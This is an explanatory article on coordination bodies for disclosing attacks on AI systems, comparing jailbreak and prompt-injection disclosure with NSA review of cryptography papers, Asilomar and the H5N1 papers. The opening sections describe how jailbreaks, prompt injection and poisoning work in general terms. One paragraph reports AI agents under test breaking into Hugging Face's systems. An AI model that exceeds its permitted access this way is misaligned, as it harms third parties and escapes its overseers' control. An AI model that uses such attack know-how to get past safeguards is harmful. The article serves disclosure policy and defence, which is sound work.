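# Coordination bodies for sharing dual-use knowledge about attacks on AI systems

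## Knowledge about attacks on AI systems and what a coordination body does

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave, leak information or drop its safeguards. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help building a weapon, and a jailbreak gets past that training. Other attacks corrupt the data a model learns from, or extract private information from the model that it absorbed in training.

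Knowledge about attacks on AI systems is dual-use because it helps both those who defend a system and those who would abuse it. A developer needs a precise account of a jailbreak to block it, but the same account would save a criminal the work of discovering it. A coordination body is an organisation that receives sensitive findings, assesses them, and decides who to tell, when, and on what terms. Cryptographers, biologists and software engineers faced versions of this dual-use problem decades before AI developers did, and their arrangements tended to begin as voluntary agreements.

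### What the knowledge consists of and who holds it

The least specific form of this knowledge is a general description of a weakness, such as that models refuse less reliably when a request is disguised in a certain way. A developer can use this description to look for the weakness in its own systems, but an attacker still has to find an input that works. A working example is the exact input that succeeded against a named model. Anyone can copy it, but it is also what a developer most needs to reproduce the fault. A tool generates working examples automatically, so people can carry out the attack without understanding it.

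Evaluators also build test sets of attack inputs to measure how well a system resists them. Publishing a test set gives attackers many working examples. It also spoils the measurement, because a developer can train a model against those particular inputs without making it more robust in general. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives both reasons for keeping its inputs secret.

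Even a defence can help an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, whose makers also built a detector for its output. When the detector screened the articles first, those that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a free copy of the detector could screen articles the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that the risk of sharing each form of knowledge depends on the recipient's skill. A new insight matters most to capable attackers who could not quite have reached it themselves, while ready-made code matters most to less capable ones.

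The people who discover flaws (finders) include red teams, company staff who attack their own employer's systems to look for flaws. Other finders are academics who study attacks, government institutes that test models, and independent people who probe public products out of curiosity or for a reward. The parties that can act on a flaw (defenders) are mostly model developers and the businesses that build products on their models. A coordinator routes reports from finders to defenders.

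In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and a Stanford programme held a workshop for experts from industry, academia and government. According to their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), most information about AI flaws came from academic research, security companies and internal red teams, and was rarely shared more widely. Several participants from industry and government wanted regular exchanges but had no trusted forum for them.

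### The publication trade-off

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model. In February 2019 its developer, OpenAI, held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. OpenAI called this staged release "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing for openness because attackers would build their own model anyway and defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show how easy it was. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people in the debate had adopted conclusions from software security without checking whether the conditions that support them also hold for AI.

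They argue that publication helps attackers only if they can understand and apply the knowledge and would not have discovered it themselves or heard it from each other. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to use the finding but not to have made it. Publication helps defenders under similar conditions, since it adds nothing for a company that already knew of the problem. But defenders also need an effective solution, people to work on it, and an affordable way to spread it to everyone at risk. If nobody can fix the problem, publishing it mostly informs people who want to exploit it.

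Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask which decision they would like to see across the whole field. They exclude the common argument that holding back achieves nothing because another group will soon publish the same result. If every team reasons that way, the field publishes everything, including findings that each team would have preferred to keep quiet. A single team cannot make the others follow its decision, which is a large part of the case for a coordination body.

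Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more varies by field. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet, so disclosure tends to favour defence once the company has had time to prepare. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. After a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively suggest that AI research is less like software than AI researchers assumed, and conclude that publication will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

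Their conclusion rests on reasoning and examples rather than measurement, and most of the examples concern people who use AI against society, such as the criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Defending against that would require people to stop trusting voices, which is harder than changing an AI system that has been attacked. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model or its filters for all users at once, as a website operator can. Whether disclosure then favours defence depends on how far the company can repair the flaw.

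### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

A programmer can fix a conventional bug by correcting particular lines of code. The weaknesses of a machine-learning model arise from the interaction of its training data and training algorithm, as the Georgetown and Stanford workshop report explains, so nobody can point to a faulty line. Fixing them may require expensive retraining or make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and it may not be feasible at all. Developers may therefore keep a system online with a known flaw and focus on reducing the harm.

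Prompt injection is an example of a flaw that is hard to repair completely. An attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will process, such as a CV that a recruiter's software reads. Database software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers can eliminate by keeping instructions and data strictly apart. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation. They predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He thinks developers may never fully mitigate the problem, and advises them to limit what a system can do if an attack succeeds.

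People who work on jailbreaks disagree about how far this pessimism extends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Google has stated that fixing such issues takes long-term effort across disciplines. Both can be right, since a filter may stop one technique but leave the underlying weakness open to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this reading. It finds that developers have made progress against attempts to bypass safeguards, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate and worst-case robustness has improved slowly. Disclosing a jailbreak can therefore still help defenders, but a coordinator cannot count on the flaw eventually being eliminated and publication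 becoming harmless.

Some weaknesses are also transferable flaws, meaning that an attack found on one model works on other developers' models. A finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed and gives that company private knowledge of its competitors' weaknesses. According to the workshop report, some attacks do not even transfer between versions of the same model, for instance when a company continually retrains it on new data. A coordinator therefore has to test whether each attack works on other models.

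Open-weight models are the hardest to repair. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters of the trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies or force their owners to install a safer version, so open-weight models are more like the building locks than a website. Few developers report precautions suited to this problem. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), none of the technical reports examined described a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, or mentioned training methods that make safeguards harder to remove.

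These differences do not necessarily require entirely new institutions. Participants in the 2022 workshop thought existing procedures for software flaws were broad enough to cover many AI flaws, as long as security staff and machine-learning specialists worked together. They met before ChatGPT's release, when most known attacks had taken place in laboratories, which is a reason to trust their conclusion somewhat less.

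### The present default: each team decides alone

Most people who find attacks on AI systems still decide for themselves what to withhold. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how model safeguards hold up over long conversations, withheld the successful inputs, offered fuller material to researchers on request, and notified no vendor because the general techniques were already public. No one else had to approve these decisions, though they may well have been sound.

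People who find a flaw and want to report it privately often have nowhere to send it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three accepted them as eligible reports. Companies that excluded AI flaws argued, among other things, that the behaviour was expected, that it had no demonstrable effect on security, or that they could not fix it directly.

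Legal risk is another obstacle, because probing a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise, by law or contract, that people who report in good faith will not face a lawsuit or other punishment. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. Even a generous clause may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak if the policy excludes jailbreaks from its scope.

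Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, a finder had to be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement with no fixed end, and the company graded the finding itself. The agreements left it unclear whether the finder could warn a second developer about a transferable flaw. Anthropic's newer channel for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks was more open, since anyone could submit without such an agreement and could tell other affected companies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, and both he and Barton-Cooper have an interest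 in better treatment of outside testers, but their complaint is consistent with Piao and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks were rarely in scope.

The MLCommons benchmark has a more developed standard for deciding what to release. Maple and colleagues recommend weighing a weakness by its severity, whether it transfers, how easily attackers could exploit it at scale, whether anyone can patch it, and its possible downstream effects. For their own release, they treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged material by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. They published an overall grade for each system, results for broad categories of attack pooled across systems, and the scoring rubric. They withheld the attack inputs, the code and the identity of the specific attacks, and kept the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to examine under controlled conditions.

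MLCommons's standard for publishing results depends on more than how horrific a topic is, as two categories show. For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems, because a lack of specialised knowledge holds most attackers back. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each system would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons anticipates publishing them once it can attach margins of error. Outside experts commented on the approach before publication, but MLCommons made the decision, and another team holding the same attacks is free to apply a different standard or none.

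### The functions and design of a coordination body

Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that seems to work on models from three developers. A coordination body starts with intake, providing a known address, a secure way to send the material, and clear terms for the sender. Its staff then verify the claim. They repeat the test because a model can answer the same input differently each time, and they also try the jailbreak on other developers' models. Next, they triage the finding, ranking it by the harm it could do and the skill it requires, and decide how quickly to act.

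The body next notifies the affected developers, preferably all at once, so that no company learns of a rival's weakness before the rival does. The parties then observe an embargo, an agreed period in which they keep the finding from the public while defenders work on it. Researchers and auditors who need the details may get them through managed access, which means the body gives sensitive material only to vetted applicants who accept conditions. Finally, the body releases the finding to the public, though not necessarily in full. It can publish a general description and credit the finder while keeping the working example restricted.

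In software security, coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public after an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has brokered it since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do the same for jailbreaks. The main adjustment is deciding when to end the embargo, because an AI coordinator may not have a patch to wait for, as a software coordinator does. It may have to choose a date or settle for a filter that blocks the reported technique. For a flaw in an open-weight model, it may decide that some details should never be published.

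Bodies with the same functions can differ greatly depending on who hosts them. A government agency may be able to offer legal protection, but companies that fear regulation will be careful about what they tell it. An industry association is closer to the engineers who make repairs and has less reason to include critics. One established form is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a US body through which an industry pools security information. The host also affects whether the arrangement is voluntary, meaning a party can stay out or leave without legal penalty, or formal, meaning it rests on statute, regulation, funding conditions or treaty.

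A body confined to a few large developers can exchange working examples of attacks with less risk of a leak, but it leaves out the smaller companies and open-weight developers whose models may have the same flaws. The founders must also define what the body covers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an association of large AI developers, warns that under a vague mandate, members can receive too many reports of little value while the people who need a particular warning don't get it. The rules also have to state what recipients may do with the material. A company that receives a rival's jailbreak could use it to test its own safeguards or to embarrass the rival in front of customers, and few members would contribute if the rules allowed both.

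### Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response

These three terms refer to activities with different participants and duties, though people often use them interchangeably. The distinctions below follow the Frontier Model Forum's brief.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ahead of trouble | After a defined event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
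| Who informs whom | Participants inform each other | Usually a company informs an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment, repair and recovery |
| Usual basis | Voluntary agreement | Law, regulation or order | The affected organisation's own plans, with outside help |

One example of information sharing is the Forum's March 2025 agreement, under which member companies exchange information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 provides for incident reporting by requiring developers of the most capable models to notify a state office of critical safety incidents.

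OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provided an example of incident response in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said that it was investigating the incident with Hugging Face and helping it strengthen its defences, and that it had told the maker of a third-party program about a previously unknown flaw in the program. The AI system was the attacker here, but the steps would be much the same if it were the target.

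A coordination body mainly shares information, and it can run into trouble where sharing overlaps with mandatory reporting and incident response. The Forum warns that a company will contribute less to a sharing forum if its contributions can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members are among the companies bound by such duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but the incentive is real. A body that accepts jailbreak findings from developers has to settle in advance whether a submission also counts as notice to a regulator. It also needs to know who will act on an urgent report, since a legal duty to report doesn't ensure that anyone is available to respond.

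## Cryptography papers and voluntary review by the NSA

Cryptography is the design of codes that keep information from unauthorized readers. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and deciphers those of foreign states, did most of the most advanced work in the United States. University researchers then began to publish in the field, and their papers were dual-use because a method that protected a bank's transfers could also hide a foreign government's messages. In the early 1980s, researchers and the NSA agreed on a voluntary system in which authors sent papers to the agency for review before publication.

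### Warnings to researchers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. They had used no classified material. The NSA still regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford* magazine. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon devised RSA, a practical public-key system. After *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, they received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

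In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He claimed that publishing cryptography papers could violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which the State Department licenses exports of weapons and related technical data. Journalists discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency disowned his letter, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative.

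His warning still affected what researchers did. The MIT group stopped distributing its paper while lawyers examined the question. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but advised Hellman to present his students' work for them because the university could more easily defend a professor. The conference went ahead in October without incident. To avoid a conflict, Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him.

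In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history for the National Academy of Sciences, reports that six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents, with penalties of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no justification, end date or route of appeal. Davida and the university's chancellor protested publicly, and the office withdrew the order in June 1978.

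The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 required the Patent Office to issue a secrecy order whenever the head of a defence agency believed that disclosure would harm national security. The House Committee on Government Operations found in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that thousands of these orders were in force at any time but no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate, which left publicity as Davida's main protection.

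### The NSA's concerns and its search for authority

The NSA worried that open publication might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break, or to replace existing codes after learning from a paper that they were weak. Research might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which attackers could exploit for years because the codes were slow to replace. According to Wallerstein, some encoding equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes to last until 2030.

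Bobby Ray Inman became the NSA's director in the summer of 1977. An internal panel told him he could do nothing, seek legislation or try voluntary compliance. He apparently tried legislation first, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to the agency's own history. Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was reluctant to limit academic freedom. In 1979 Inman warned in a public speech that the NSA would seek legal powers over publication unless the parties found another satisfactory solution. Voluntary review was thus the agency's second choice, and researchers negotiated it knowing that the agency still wanted a law.

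The NSA had more success through research funding. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund cryptography, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research, found no basis for this. Two years later the NSF agreed to send the NSA relevant grant proposals for comment but kept the final decision. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that they seek NSA money instead. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his work. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography.

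The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 on the condition that he report any result that might require classification and delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a different version. Such terms bound the researchers who accepted them, so part of the system was already formal before voluntary review began.

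### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980, at Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included Davida, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The NSF paid for the work. The group had to find a way to meet the NSA's concerns without unduly hampering research or violating the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press.

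The group first considered a mandatory system, in which authors would have to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA. It rejected the idea partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Members had neither sought nor received security clearances, so they accepted the need for some restraint only as a working hypothesis. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

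In 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial. The NSA would first consult the technical societies and define the research areas it wanted to review. An author working in one of those areas would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even after losing an appeal, the author could publish the paper unchanged, and the journal was free to print it.

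The appeal committee gave authors a hearing outside the agency, but the NSA still decided how much to explain, so an author might have to choose whether to cut a result without knowing why it was dangerous. The agency also had a conflict of interest, because it exploited weaknesses in foreign codes as well as fixing those in American ones. A coordination body for AI attacks would have the same conflict if its host organization also used such attacks to gather intelligence.

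Davida was the only member to dissent. He opposed any restraint and argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that government controls were necessary.

*A 'threat' to free research*, a June 1981 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reports a different objection from an NSF advisory committee on mathematics and computing. The committee wanted researchers only to inform the NSA of what their papers contained. The agency would then have to take legal action to prevent publication. This would have given the NSA the same early warning without letting it stop a paper simply by asking.

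### How many papers authors submitted

Authors had submitted 25 papers by 1982, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), which relies on a congressional hearing held that March. Wallerstein put the total at about 46 later that year. The NSA thought two of those papers had implications for national security, and the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein does not say whether the authors changed the papers or withheld them.

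Later accounts are less exact. USACM (1994), the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, reported in *Codes, Keys, and Conflicts* that some authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request and others had received suggestions for minor changes. It said such requests were few and found no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) gives the same assessment but cites the USACM report for it, so it adds little independent support.

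The sources also disagree about when the system ended. USACM and the National Research Council both described it as still operating in the mid-1990s, but Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The procedure may have remained available after most authors had stopped using it, which would explain the disagreement. None of these accounts identifies who stopped submitting papers, or when.

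### Did voluntary review fail?

Pierce (1984) argued in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the voluntary review system had failed because researchers would not cooperate. He quoted the journalist James Bamford's judgement that they had "all but officially ignored" it. He also cited a protest by a subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors, and a scientist who had turned down an NSF grant because he feared the NSA would control his work.

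The number of submissions does not fit this picture. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. Bamford's book also came out in 1982, the same year the NSA set out its procedures in a letter to the American Mathematical Society, so he was judging the system early. However, MIT already routinely sent all its cryptography results to the NSA, so some of the 46 papers may have come from institutions that would have shared them anyway.

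Pierce argued more persuasively that a voluntary system could not guarantee that the NSA would see every relevant paper. The NSA wanted to see them all because its greatest fear was a "blockbuster" that revealed a radical breakthrough. An author could defeat the purpose of the system by not submitting such a paper, and punishing the author afterwards would not make the result secret again. Wallerstein, whose account is more favourable, also reports that the NSA was dissatisfied. It disliked the precedent and thought it risky for journals to consider a manuscript while its own review was under way.

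Voluntary review let the NSA raise concerns about particular papers with little apparent disruption to research, but it could not give the agency control over the field, so whether it succeeded depends on its purpose. There is also little evidence that it prevented harm. Inman later said that the damage to intelligence had been smaller than he expected because there was almost no demand for encryption outside governments at first. That low early demand may explain the lack of serious incidents as much as the review does.

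Wallerstein warned against assuming that voluntary review would suit other sciences. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA understood their work because it used cryptography itself, and few papers caused it concern. Many more people research attacks on AI, including company staff and hobbyists who may never submit anything to a journal. A reviewer who relied on journal submissions would miss much of what they find.

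Pierce's comparison with older voluntary censorship suggests that the scope of the request also matters. During the First World War, the US government asked reporters to withhold damaging information, but publications outside the scheme printed it. In the Second World War, the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code listing the kinds of military information to withhold, and compliance was generally good. Researchers may likewise cooperate more readily with a request about specific results than with one covering a whole subject.

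### Why review never became law

The main legal obstacle was the rule against prior restraint, which is government action that stops someone from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts allow prior restraint only in narrow circumstances. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the President's science adviser that ITAR was unconstitutional where it restrained private-sector scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, and the NSA continued to tell the study group that ITAR allowed the government to restrain such disclosures.

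Congress had authorised prior restraint for nuclear weapons research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about making such weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 a court relied on the Act to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The case ended after another publication printed similar information, so even a valid restraint had limited practical effect.

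The government can also enforce secrecy against people who have agreed to it. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency employee, to submit his writings for review. He had published a book without doing so, and the court awarded the government his profits from it. Independent cryptographers had signed no such contract, although those who accepted NSF grants had agreed to some conditions. Pierce thought Congress could constitutionally require limited review if it passed a specific law with adequate safeguards, including review by a court, but Congress never created such a requirement.

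The NSA's own legislative proposal was much broader. It would have covered any publication likely to have a "discernible adverse impact" on national security and made it a crime to publish in the field without the agency's permission. Hellman pointed out a practical weakness in any such law: researchers would give many talks about a result before submitting it to a journal.

Research abroad was another obstacle. In 1986 Shamir, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, all at Israel's Weizmann Institute, developed a way for people to prove their identity without revealing any secret. They applied for a US patent, and the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. *Moths to the Flame* recounts that they had already presented the work in America, Europe and Israel. Shamir wrote to his colleagues asking them to destroy their copies. The government later lifted the order, and Landau (1988)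 reports that the NSA appears to have helped.

Commercial demand strengthened the case for openness. According to Pierce, American banks were already moving about $400 billion a day by computer in the early 1980s. Wallerstein noted that too much secrecy could harm national security by leaving businesses exposed to fraud and sabotage. Congress later sided with civilian control in a related dispute. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made a civilian agency responsible for security standards for unclassified federal computers, with the NSA as its adviser. In the Act's legislative history, a House committee criticised the NSA's secretiveness and its attempts to stop or control academic research. By then, Davida's fear that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review looked less likely to come true.

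### Export control and the courts

The government kept more control over products than over papers. ITAR treated encryption devices as munitions, so companies needed a licence to sell them abroad. In 1996 most products with keys longer than 40 bits still fell under these rules. A longer key gives an attacker more possible keys to try, so the limit kept the strongest products out of ordinary export. According to Foley, American companies had little reason to develop strong encryption they couldn't sell abroad. Foreign companies could build their own products from published American designs.

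In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called Clipper, an encryption chip. Two government agencies would each hold part of each chip's key, and police with legal authorisation could obtain both parts and decode a conversation. Wider use of such chips would have allowed the government to relax export limits without losing access. Civil liberties groups and most academic cryptographers objected, a researcher found a flaw in the design in 1994, and few people adopted the chip. President Clinton removed commercial encryption from the munitions list in 1996, but the Commerce Department continued to require export licences for many products.

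These licensing rules also covered source code, the text in which programmers write software, so they again raised the question of prior restraint. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case.

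The government revised the rules on 14 January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, report that the computer industry saw the change as a victory after a long struggle. The NSA had come to support looser controls in the late 1990s, according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Because the government changed the rules first, the appeals court never issued a final ruling on whether they were constitutional. Governments later used export control again for intrusion software.

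## Publication limits in biology, from Asilomar to managed access

Biologists began restricting their own research in 1974, before any government required it. They feared laboratory accidents, so they limited certain experiments but not publication. Publication became the main issue in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on how a deadly influenza virus could spread more easily. US officials asked the journals to leave out key details but later dropped the request, partly because nobody had a way to get those details to the people who needed them. A non-profit now shares the withheld details of one paper on DNA screening with people who need them.

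### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining DNA from two sources. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Some scientists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. After a conference in June 1973, the biologists Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll described the concern in a public letter. The National Academy of Sciences then asked the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to lead a committee on the subject.

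According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, Berg's committee met in April 1974 and recommended that scientists temporarily stop the most dangerous experiments. The committee also recommended that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up an advisory committee and draft guidelines, and that researchers hold an international meeting to decide what to do next.

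The committee could not force anyone to stop, but no laboratory is widely known to have broken the moratorium. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, which made a breach easier to notice. The scientists who made the request were also giving up experiments of their own, and the request covered a short list of experiments for a limited time.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* lists about 150 scientists from several countries, lawyers and 16 journalists as attending. After four days most participants agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines, though some dissented. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only careful laboratory practice, while riskier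 work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments.

The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. This made agreement easier, because a scientist could publish everything about an experiment and still carry it out safely. The conference is therefore a good precedent for researchers agreeing on precautions, but a weaker one for deciding who should receive dangerous knowledge.

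### How the guidelines became binding

The NIH's advisory committee first met immediately after Asilomar and recommended basing the agency's guidelines on the conference's conclusions. The NIH director issued the guidelines in June 1976. Congress had not passed a law on the subject, so the NIH enforced them through its grants, and a university that ignored them could lose its funding. The NIH later extended the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that accepted its money for such work, including projects that someone else paid for.

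Funding conditions worked well because the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, but they did not apply to companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced bills to cover everyone, but none became law, and the NIH could only invite companies to comply.

Some local governments went further. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning the research, including at Harvard and MIT, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts. In 1977 the council instead passed an ordinance allowing the research if laboratories followed the NIH guidelines and some extra local conditions. The ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including private companies that moved there later.

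The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear. The moratorium and the early guidelines probably delayed the research by two or three years at most. The guidelines have lasted much longer than the alarm, and in March 2026 ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, was still advising the NIH on possible updates to its biosafety policy.

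Other countries quickly adopted similar technical standards, partly because their scientists had attended Asilomar and often worked with American laboratories. Each government enforced the standards with the legal powers it already had. Britain set up a national advisory group in 1976. Two years later, while the United States still relied on grant conditions, Britain used its workplace safety law to require laboratories to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work. West Germany first issued guidelines for publicly funded research and passed a law in 1990. That year the European Community required all its members to regulate laboratory work with genetically modified microorganisms.

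### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately studied whether it could become more contagious. Each team modified the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. In October 2011, Fouchier's team had a paper under consideration at *Science*, and Kawaoka's had one at *Nature*.

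The NIH had funded both projects, and the US government referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended withholding key details because someone might use them to create and release a dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board wanted the journals to publish the general findings without the methods needed to repeat the work.

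The NSABB could only advise, like the Public Cryptography Study Group's appeal committee. The journals were willing to consider the request, but the editor of *Science* wanted the government to set out how responsible scientists could obtain the missing details. Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating could use the details to look for similar changes in local viruses, and vaccine researchers might also need them.

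The government had no suitable way to provide this access. It could generally classify only information it owned, produced or controlled, with exceptions for nuclear weapons information and certain patent applications. Its own rules barred it from classifying basic research that was not clearly related to national security. A 1985 presidential directive also made classification the proper means of restricting federally funded basic research on security grounds, which left little room for a category between secret and public.

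Classification would have been a poor solution even if it had been lawful. Many of the people who needed the details were foreign health officials without US security clearances. An unclassified government archive could have faced demands for release under freedom of information law. Sending restricted papers abroad could also have required export licences, because the usual exemption for scientific research applies to work intended for publication. Someone would have had to vet applicants from many countries, and no organisation had the mandate or staff to do it.

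Influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of experiment in January 2012. On 16 and 17 February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together the two lead scientists, journal representatives, health officials and other influenza specialists in Geneva. The participants agreed that a system for restricted access would take too long to create because national laws differed. They preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay rather than publish incomplete versions immediately. They also wanted the pause to continue while experts reviewed safety and the public learned more about the work.

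Most of the participants worked on influenza or public health, so they may have given more weight to the benefits of publication than a group of security specialists would have. There were also diplomatic reasons to share the results. Fouchier had started from a virus collected in Indonesia, which had complained for years that poor countries supplied samples without receiving a fair share of the benefits. In 2011 WHO members had adopted an agreement on sharing both samples and benefits. Keeping the findings among a few rich countries would have weakened that agreement soon after it was adopted.

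### The board's reversal and Dutch export law

The NSABB reviewed revised versions of the papers on 29 and 30 March 2012. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

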